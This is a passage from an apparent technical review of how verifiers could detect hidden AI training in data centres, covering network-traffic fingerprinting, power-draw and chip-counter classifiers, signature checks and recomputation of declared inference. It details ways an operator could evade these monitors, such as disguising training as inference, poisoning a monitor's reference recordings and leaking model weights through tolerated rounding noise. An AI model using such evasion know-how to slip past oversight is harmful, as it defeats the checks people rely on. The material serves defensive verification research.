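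| Near term | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Attestation that withstands a state, counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

A national regulator could do much of its work with mechanisms that can be deployed now, because it has legal power over the companies it supervises. A treaty would need mechanisms that withstand hostile states, and most of these still require research and development. The main exception is physical inspection, which is available today and central to treaty verification. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. A programme that started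 today might therefore take five and a half to eight years. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries, leaving fewer chokepoints at which governments could require the new features.

One researcher made these ratings from published work, without an expert panel or new tests, so the order is more reliable than the dates. Ansari also observes that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote most of the governance literature that mentions hardware mechanisms, and that they seldom asked whether engineers could build them. Hardware-security researchers, in turn, rarely consider governance. If Ansari is right, a project that already has one kind of expert may gain more from hiring someone who can work with both kinds than from hiring another of the same.

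### Fingerprinting the traffic instead

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to avoid relying on the operator's chips. The verifier uses a network tap to record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving the data centre, and can later ask the operator to account for any of it. The design focuses on sites that run language models for outside customers, and assumes every route out of the building passes through the tap.

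The tap sits just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming internet traffic, so it can read customers' requests and the model's answers. It computes a hash over each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the packets. The verifier can't turn a hash back into text, but if the operator later presents altered packets, their hashes won't match the ones the verifier holds.

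Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. The model gives an answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to produce exactly those 150 packets, and even one altered token would give a different hash. Covering more packets with each hash saves storage but makes each challenge more work. With one hash a month, a single challenge would require the whole month's traffic.

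Hashes protect the operator's secrets only if the text behind them is hard to guess. Language models choose from a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a verifier who received the hash of a single token in a standard format could identify it by hashing every token in the vocabulary. The design's developers calculate that a specialised chip could compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to recover almost four tokens chosen at random, or about seven in ordinary text if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. Putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together, solves the problem. An engineer looking for this cryptographic weakness has to know how a language model's output is structured and sent.

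#### How each side can watch the other's equipment

Someone still has to supply the processor that computes the hashes. If the verifier supplied it, the operator would suspect it of leaking data, and if the operator supplied it, the verifier would suspect it of producing false hashes. The design uses a processor that the verifier trusts and lets the operator watch its output through a passive optical splitter. The splitter is a glass component that diverts part of the light in one fibre into another, and it has no software to subvert. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the operator from sending light back through the splitter to interfere with the verifier's copy of the output.

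The operator can therefore compute the hashes from its own records and check that the verifier has received only those hashes. The processor might still leak information through the timing of each hash, so a second device, controlled by the operator, evens out the timing. The verifier then uses another splitter to check that this device has not altered the hashes. Each side trusts its own processors and can check what the other side's processors send.

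An operator could also smuggle information out in packet headers, which contain some values that the sender may choose freely. Part of the tap, called an active warden, overwrites these values. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, because outsiders could otherwise hijack connections. But whichever side picked the new values could use them to send its own messages.

The operator and the verifier therefore generate the values together. Each picks a random number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Because neither side could adapt its number to the other's, the result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. The two sides prepare these values in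 advance and the warden uses them in a fixed order, so both sides can confirm through their splitters that it used the right one. The warden also sends packets on a fixed schedule, since their timing could carry information too.

#### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't need to examine all the traffic. It picks k hashes at random, and for each one the operator sends the original packets to a secured facility. There the parties confirm that the packets match the hash and run the declared work again. If a fraction p of the records is false, each check misses them with probability 1 − p, so by the formula already used for fake chips the chance of finding at least one is

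1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The total number of records has practically no effect on how much the verifier learns from the 3,200 checks. Under the design's most wasteful assumptions, with a separate hash for every token, a site with 100,000 chips would produce 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year. The verifier would learn as much from the checks there as at a site a hundredth of the size.

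The 96 per cent figure assumes that the verifier chooses its sample after the operator has committed to the records, which the hashes ensure. It also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If the rerun exposed only half of the false records checked, p would in effect fall to 0.0005 and the chance of detection to about 80 per cent. The verifier would then need 6,400 checks to get back to 96 per cent. Improving the tap would not raise the share of false records that a rerun exposes.

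#### What has been built so far

The tap's developers have simulated it in Python but report no hardware prototype, and they say the setup still needs empirical validation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. The developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts.

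The evidence for the components is better. Other researchers have built wardens that handle 100-gigabit links, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record the exact time of trades. Many such taps use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A factory backdoor is harder to plan in these chips because the manufacturer can't know which circuits they will contain. Storage looks affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips, the developers calculate that the operator would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

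As a next step, they recommend that specialists in cybersecurity and physical security try to defeat the device. An alignment researcher could help build the demonstration, mainly by setting up the language model and the software that serves it.

### What can still get past the tap

A tap at the edge of the data centre records traffic, so it provides no direct evidence of computation that stays inside. An operator could declare a quarter of its chips idle, train a forbidden model on them and keep the model in the building without falsifying any records. The developers acknowledge that their device makes it harder to remove results but does not directly prevent the hidden work. A model that never leaves could still be useful if the operator can get short answers out of it. The verifier therefore also has to check that the declared work accounts for the capacity of the chips.

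The tap also cannot block every attempt to remove results. Information could leave by routes other than the tapped cables, such as radio signals, which only physical monitoring of the building can address. On the cables themselves, the main gap is that a verifier has to tolerate some hardware noise, which lets the operator hide some information in the model's answers. The developers estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak up to about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This rate assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer, but it is far higher than the other channels they examined would allow.

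The most promising way to close this gap is to make the model's output exactly reproducible, so that the verifier no longer has to tolerate any difference. Engineers have to control and record the kernels, the batches and how the work is divided among chips. The worst known weakness in a device built from network hardware is therefore a problem for machine-learning systems engineers, since better cryptography would not fix it.

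Additional taps between the servers could capture some of the computation itself, including the updates that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would receive around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyse the data on the spot. Traffic between individual chips reaches terabytes a second, and NVIDIA's connections are proprietary, so adding taps there would mean modifying some of the most advanced parts of the hardware. Working out from the samples whether the cluster ran only the work that the operator declared is also still an open research problem.

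## Telling training from other work by power draw and chip readings

A network tap can miss hidden training that stays inside a data centre, but the operator still has to power the chips. A busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one, so a meter on the supply cable would expose an operator that had declared its chips idle. The operator would do better to claim that the chips were doing permitted work, such as inference. Workload classification tests that claim by using power draw or similar signals to infer whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. In 2026 several researchers tried this on real chips and also tried to fool their own detectors.

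### Why training leaves a trace

A training step begins with a forward pass, which is the same work as inference. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic because it needs two large matrix multiplications per layer instead of one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other carries the calculation back to the previous layer. The optimiser then updates the weights.

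Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. That is true for a given amount of text, but a power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip processes. A chip that only reads prompts can draw about as much power as one that is training, while processing more text. Rahman and Tajdari also found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups did an amount of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory that was within the range for training. Since average activity can't reliably separate the two, a detector has to use the pattern over time.

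Inference has two phases. In "prefill" the chip reads the prompt, using forward passes much like those of training. In "decode" it generates the answer one token at a time and spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Prefill is easier to mistake for training, but it has no optimiser update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identify this update as the most recognisable part of a training step. During the update the chip reads and rewrites many numbers but does little arithmetic, so its current drops briefly.

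In a cluster, power draw also follows a slower cycle. The chips all compute at once, then exchange their results, and draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by around 30 per cent during the exchange.

### Learning from labelled examples

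The verifier can record many examples of training and other work on its own chips, label them, and use them to fit a classifier, a program that learns to tell the labelled groups apart. It then applies the classifier to readings from the operator's chips.

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work using nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They used a random forest classifier, in which 400 decision trees vote on each 30-second window of readings. In 98.2 per cent of windows it correctly judged whether the chip was training, and it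 wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the windows that contained no training. Its accuracy on undisguised work was also at least 99 per cent when the chip model being tested was left out of the examples it learned from, so a verifier may not need recordings from every type of chip.

These results assume that the operator can't falsify the counters, which requires the kind of tamper protection described earlier. In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested their classifier on language models that weren't in its training data. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training and inference were hard to tell apart in this test because the inference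 recordings were of prefill at the same batch size as training, but the test didn't include decode.

The probe took about 10 million readings a second. Cutting that rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, because nearly all the useful signal was at low frequencies. This finding comes from signal analysis, and it matters for cost because a verifier might need thousands of these sensors.

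### Disguises missing from the examples

Nearly half of the training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection were disguised. Over five rounds, they devised ways to make training look like other work, measured how often the classifier missed them, and refitted it on recordings of the new disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. After refitting, the classifier caught every disguise represented among its examples.

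A real operator won't supply examples, so they also left out one family at a time and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was then 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed by someone who could inspect the classifier. In the hardest family it was only 42.6 per cent. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 per cent as the average for unseen disguises, but in the original paper that figure covers the whole collection, with examples of each disguise available.)

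The hardest family mixed a little light training into a lot of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of four disguises and left each disguise in turn out of the examples their classifier learned from. The classifier caught three of the left-out disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth, which resembled the hardest family in the earlier experiment, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time.

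Knowledge of the training loop largely solved this problem. The optimiser update took up only about 1 per cent of the five-second recording, so it barely changed the quantities that the classifier calculated over the whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update itself, which appears as a short dip in the current. They measure the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level).

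If the current is normally at 10 units and falls to 3.2 for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.68, about the typical value for this disguise. The rule flags a recording if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 in this test) and the dip consists mainly of low frequencies. It includes the second condition because an idle moment can also produce a dip. With the rule, detection of the fourth disguise rose to at least 98 per cent. The researchers chose the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on the recordings used for calibration, but it added some on recordings held back from calibration.

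This weak spot may matter less for a limit on large training runs than one would expect from the figures. The disguise depends on training that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, which suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one. It also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in the cases Gargiulo and Kulp measured. An operator that loses half its speed needs twice as many chips or twice as much time, and either gives the verifier more to find.

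But a state could probably devise better disguises. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all of theirs in PyTorch, a standard software library, whereas a state's engineers could rewrite the kernels. In the last round, an evader who could inspect the existing classifier escaped it up to 94 per cent of the time until Rahman and Tajdari refitted it. A verifier would be unwise to assume that its classifier will stay secret. The paper concludes that its results move the field "from the ML problem to the hardware security problem", meaning that the remaining task is to protect the counters. That conclusion seems premature while an unfamiliar disguise can still succeed more than half the time. Finding this weakness took adversarial testing, because the accuracy on honest workloads did not reveal it.

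### Comparing a chip with its own permitted work

A verifier can record the work that the operator declares and flag anything that differs, without knowing what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls this a signature check and credits Scher and Thiergart with describing it. It would be harder to evade than a check that looks for training, because the operator would have to make hidden training look like the declared work, not just unlike training.

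The experiment, published in November 2026, again used a current probe on one H200 and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that these splits quickly separate from the rest. It scored overlapping five-second windows, and an alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold. The test recordings contained 192 episodes of training, each between five seconds and four minutes long, hidden in declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds, although it had received no examples of training. A classifier fitted on the same chip with labelled examples of training also caught all 188.

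The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during idle time. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, which was all decode and lasted less than half an hour. With so little data, the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the 95 per cent upper bound).

#### When the reference recording is wrong

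The signature check is only as reliable as its reference set of recordings of permitted work. Kimpson divides this set into two parts. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like from the first part, and the second part sets the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of its windows exceed. If the operator runs training while the verifier records the second part, the training's high scores raise the threshold.

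When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, only 90 seconds in half an hour of recording, the monitor could no longer detect the best-hidden run. The monitor raised no additional alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the first part of the reference contained only decode, while the second part also included idling. The monitor scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of training, and it missed all 188 training episodes. When neither part included idling, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, which makes the monitor useless but is a failure the verifier would notice.

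Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work the verifier knows is training. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training, so one test would have exposed it. But the monitor corrupted by 18 windows of training would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. The test therefore has to use training disguised as well as the operator's might be, and designing it takes the same adversarial skill as designing the disguises.

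Inspectors must also ensure that nothing else runs on the chips while they record the reference. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is a genuine warhead. Inspectors will have to return and record over several sessions, because a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode recorded on other days.

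Classifiers also have trouble when conditions change. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to new recordings. One caught every run in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill but missed the best-hidden run entirely. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets of recordings differ in sampling rate and filtering. Even so, a verifier could not have known which result to expect.

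### One alarm in 8.8 hours, across 100,000 chips

False alarms are a small nuisance on a single chip, but they add up in a data centre. If Kimpson's rate of one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours applied to 100,000 chips, the verifier would receive

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour.

If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the work would occupy about 1,900 people around the clock. The experiment was too short to show how often inference would trigger alarms, and the number could be anywhere from hardly any to an upper bound of 630,000 an hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a site of 100,000 chips would produce fewer than ten false alarms an hour would take about 30,000 chip-hours of declared inference without a single alarm, and Kimpson had 0.475 chip-hours.

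The classifier based on built-in counters has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are secretly being used for training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari report, the classifier would flag about 990 of them in a given window, but it would also flag about 3,000 of the other 99,000 chips, so about three out of four flags would be false.

The verifier can do much better by considering the chips together. The illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations needed about 800 chips for a year, and if the monitor worked, all 800 would be in alarm for most of that time. In Kimpson's idle recordings, the monitor was in alarm for at most about 0.1 per cent of the time, which would mean about 100 false alarms at any moment among 100,000 chips. An additional 800 would be easy to see if false alarms on different chips were independent. They may not be, because a software update could change how inference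 looks on thousands of chips at once. Only recordings from many chips can show how often that happens.

An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and it also flagged a run that computed updates but discarded them all. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A service that runs hundreds of models for changing customers would have to declare every kind of work it does, and the verifier would have to record each one. The experiment used a single small model, so it doesn't show how quickly that burden would grow.

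### Measuring a whole facility

One meter on a building's power supply would replace 100,000 probes. Kimpson and colleagues examined this option using simulated data. They look for a once-a-second rhythm in a cluster's power draw, which is almost absent from a single chip because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, an older NVIDIA chip drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts. The single-chip experiments therefore can't show how visible a large run would be from outside, and they may make it look harder to detect than it is. Rahman and Tajdari did test machines with up to eight chips, and their classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the multi-chip disguises, even without examples of the disguise in question.

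The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and a hot chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted considerably. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for following a drifting signal from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for the path through them that has the highest score:

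score = (1/n) × [sum of L over the n frames − sum of the jumps between frames].

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at the chosen frequency to the typical level in that frame. Moving one frequency step, a sixteenth of a cycle per second, subtracts one point from a path's score, so the move raises the total only if the signal at the new frequency is more than about 2.7 times as strong. A training run scores high even when its rhythm drifts, but inference does not, because no smooth path can follow its irregular fluctuations.

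This method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows, which would be about three a day for the facility. Kimpson and colleagues cut that to about one false alarm in a thousand days of monitoring by combining evidence from many windows. A fairly modest meter would be enough, as long as it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

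Only one of the eight disguises tested often defeated the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the verifier caught 87 per cent of the runs over a full day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, requiring 93 per cent more computation for the same result in a small experiment on a real chip. Whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

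The main weakness of this work is its simulated data. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power and haven't checked it against a real facility. Other regular loads, such as inference on large batches of stored documents, could set off the alarm. So could permitted training, because the meter detects a rhythm but doesn't measure the size of the training run. An operator could also install enough energy storage to smooth out the signal, as some data centres may do anyway to protect the grid, and the verifier would then have to move its meter closer to the chips. Almost all of these questions are about signal analysis. The exception is how much an operator would have to sacrifice to disguise training, which depends on how training works.

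### How much work a chip did

A limit expressed in operations raises a different question, which is how much computation took place. In principle energy should answer it, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ everything else, such as cooling. The verifier measures P and wants F, but it doesn't know r. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If declared work could plausibly use anywhere between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, an operator that did it for 1 unit would have half a unit per operation left to spend on hidden work.

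Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100 chips to calculate the most hidden computation that a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This upper bound is cautious, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

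If the A100 result carried over to a site of 10,000 H100s, even 5.9 per cent of a year's capacity would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the size of the illustrative forbidden run. Energy readings can therefore help detect a large violation, but they can't enforce a limit near 10²⁵ operations by themselves.

A verifier can also check whether a chip is busy by sending it a puzzle and timing the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers this method for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. In the paper's tests, answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays.

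A second version tests the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a hash that the chip can calculate only by reading the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer comes late. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of random data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice. The test could help check chips that the operator declares idle, but it shows only that something is occupying the chip. The competing models in the experiment were running inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests gave false alarms or missed violations. The work draws on cryptography and detailed knowledge of chip memory.

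### Whether any of this needed alignment research

None of these methods examines what a model has learned. Rahman and Tajdari chose their counters partly because the readings reveal nothing about the weights, the training data or the program, all of which operators would be reluctant to expose. A monitor that operators can accept therefore leaves out the material an interpretability researcher works with.

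Research on deception is closer to the adversarial testing in these experiments. Deception researchers routinely ask how a subject might game a test, which would have been useful in all three experiments on hidden training. But security engineers ask this too, and no result here depended on a theory of why a model might deceive. The search for the optimiser update was the step most likely to have failed without the right person, but anyone who had spent months watching training runs might have thought of it, whether or not they were an alignment researcher.

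The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Ansari warns that their signatures could converge as developers put more computation into inference and find more powerful ways to adapt existing models. A classifier that looks for training would then have fewer differences to detect. A signature check could still show whether a chip was doing its declared work, but that helps only if the verifier can confirm the declaration.

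## Recomputing a sample of the declared work

The most direct way to confirm a declaration is to redo part of the work. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips spent March answering customers' questions with a certain model. The verifier picks some of the answers, puts the same questions to the same model on a machine it trusts, and compares the results. This is called recomputation, and it addresses Goal 1A, that the declared work is what the chips really did. Most recent progress has been on recomputing inference, and recomputing training is harder. Verifying a limit on training requires both, because an operator can disguise forbidden training as inference or as permitted training.

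### From the operator's record to the rerun

The procedure has four steps.

1. The operator stores a record of each piece of work and sends the verifier a hash of it. For a chatbot's answer, the record holds the question, the answer, the settings and a hash that identifies the model's weights.
2. The verifier picks some of the records at random, as it does with the network tap.
3. The operator delivers those records and the model to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have inspected and guard together.
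4. The cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the results agree.

The rerun itself is cheap for inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, works through a case with 3,200 requests, each with about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Every weight costs one multiplication and one addition, so the rerun takes

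2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One H100 at full speed could do that in just over an hour, for the same number of checks as in the network-tap example.

Baker and colleagues want a declaration to be faithful, meaning that running the declared work produces the claimed result, and unique, meaning that nobody could practically have produced the declaration without doing that work. A rerun checks only faithfulness. Uniqueness is less of a concern for inference, since the obvious way to get a model's answer is to run the model. For training, an operator might be able to construct a convincing record of a run that never happened.

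### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round as they add. The order of addition can therefore affect the result even when a chip is working correctly. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

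An AI chip adds thousands of products to calculate each number, and it splits them among circuits that work in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, which the software chooses partly by batch size. Batch size depends on how many other customers are asking questions at that moment. Because of rounding, different splits can give slightly different sums. These tiny differences can change which token a language model picks, and because each token affects the choice of the next, one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same software produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the token it rated highest.

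The verifier therefore can't compare results by hash, because honest results can differ. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that trained models have the same problem. A hash can show that nobody has altered a file of weights, but not whether the declared training produced them, because honest retraining won't reproduce the file bit for bit. The verifier can either work out how much difference to tolerate or find a way to eliminate it.

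### Token-DiFR: scoring each token against a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), that tolerates some disagreement but leaves the operator little room to exploit it. The method relies on how most current inference software picks tokens.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software adds random noise to the logits, so that the model doesn't always give the same answer, and outputs the token with the highest total. For token i the total is

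zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, gᵢ is noise drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The software calculates the noise from a starting number, the seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, and an honest operator's totals can differ from the verifier's only through rounding in the logits.

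The verifier doesn't generate a new answer. It feeds the question and the claimed answer through the model together, as in prefill, which often handles three to five times as many tokens a second as generating them. This gives it the logits at every position. The score for one position is

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(claimed token).

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. With a temperature of 1 and shared noise of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the totals are 2.2, 2.4 and 0.4, so the verifier would pick the second token. If the operator also claims the second token, δ is zero. If it claims the first, δ is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, a gap small enough that slightly different rounding might have changed which token was picked. If it claims the third, δ is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, which is hard to explain by rounding.

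A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens. It caps each token's score so that one extreme score can't dominate the average, and gives the maximum score to any token that the declared settings would have excluded. It then compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs on trusted hardware.

#### What it caught

Karvonen and colleagues tested three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each set-up. The verifier's token matched the operator's more than 98 per cent of the time. When the two differed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

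The main form of cheating they tested was quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. An operator that declares a 16-bit model but runs a 4-bit version needs about a quarter of the memory for the weights, and could use the freed memory for undeclared work. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers considered only thresholds that would flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. Reliable detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a subtler change, in which the operator kept the weights intact but used 8 bits instead of 16 for the model's working memory of the conversation.

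Much of Token-DiFR's ability to detect changes comes from the shared seed. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the claimed tokens are under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the quantised model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as improbable as the honest model's. The simpler test's detection rate fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still caught the change.

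Token-DiFR worked less well on the 30-billion-parameter model. When the researchers accepted several chip types and set-ups as honest, the average score no longer distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0, but combining the scores in a way that gave more weight to rare large gaps did. A second software library, running the same model honestly, diverged about as much as the 8-bit cheat. The researchers left it out of the honest group and say that users must decide which differences to accept. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate this, and an operator that planned to cheat would argue for a generous tolerance. Only someone who knows how inference libraries behave could tell whether the operator's argument was honest.

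#### Comparing internal activations

A degraded model often picks the same token as the original, so comparing tokens can miss the degradation. Activation-DiFR instead compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Each token usually has at least 4,096 of them, which is too many to store and send for every token. Both sides therefore use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which compresses the activations a into a fingerprint f = Pa of perhaps eight numbers. The verifier repeats the calculation, compresses its own activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. This random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart tend to have fingerprints that are far apart.

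This variant detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and its fingerprints took up 25 to 75 per cent less data than those of earlier methods. The operator has to run the full model to produce valid fingerprints, so it would save no compute by also running a less demanding version. But the fingerprints don't show how the operator chose the tokens. It could write any text, run the model over it and submit valid fingerprints. The operator also has to modify its inference software to record the fingerprints, whereas Token-DiFR works with unmodified standard software.

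### Treating rounding errors as a fingerprint

A covert adversary can exploit any tolerance. It can hide a message in the choice between nearly tied tokens, the leak that troubled the designers of the network tap, or blame noise for discrepancies caused by altered software. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that most of this noise is deterministic. The chip adds numbers in a fixed order, and a verifier who knows the order can reproduce every bit of the result.

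Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA chips and got identical bits whenever the hardware and software conditions were the same. Different physical cards of the same type agreed with each other, and the H100 agreed with the H200, which has the same arithmetic circuits. The A100 and the H100 did not agree. The operator would have to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format it used
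- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it usually takes one extra whole number per step. With all five recorded, the comparison becomes pass or fail. The rounding errors also become evidence, because an operator that used a different type of chip than it declared would usually get the last digits wrong.

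#### Predicting an NVIDIA chip's last digit on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not have the operator's type of chip, or may not trust it. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of the AI chip. It has to reproduce, for example, how the A100's matrix circuits add eight products at a time and drop bits beyond a certain point. NVIDIA chips also approximate exponentials in a non-standard way, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input, more than four billion, through a chip and stored the results in a four-gigabyte table. Another catalogue records which kernel NVIDIA's software library picks for each matrix size.

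The emulator reproduced a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In a test of one attention block (the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other), it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. It matched the other main type of block on four types of chip. Cankaya mostly tested blocks one at a time but also confirmed a pass through all 36 layers, on an A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

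Emulation can't yet reproduce every result. "Atomic" operations add numbers in whatever order the parallel circuits finish, so even the same chip gives different results each time. In Cankaya's tests, these operations appeared only in certain kernels for models stored as whole numbers, and switching kernels made one such model reproducible. On H100-generation chips, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses proprietary kernels for short texts. These always give the same result, so a rerun on an H100 would work, but the emulator got 38 per cent of the values wrong at one stage of a 100-token text. Cankaya didn't emulate other makers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the largest models. Several mixture-of-experts models did give identical results in repeated runs on real chips.

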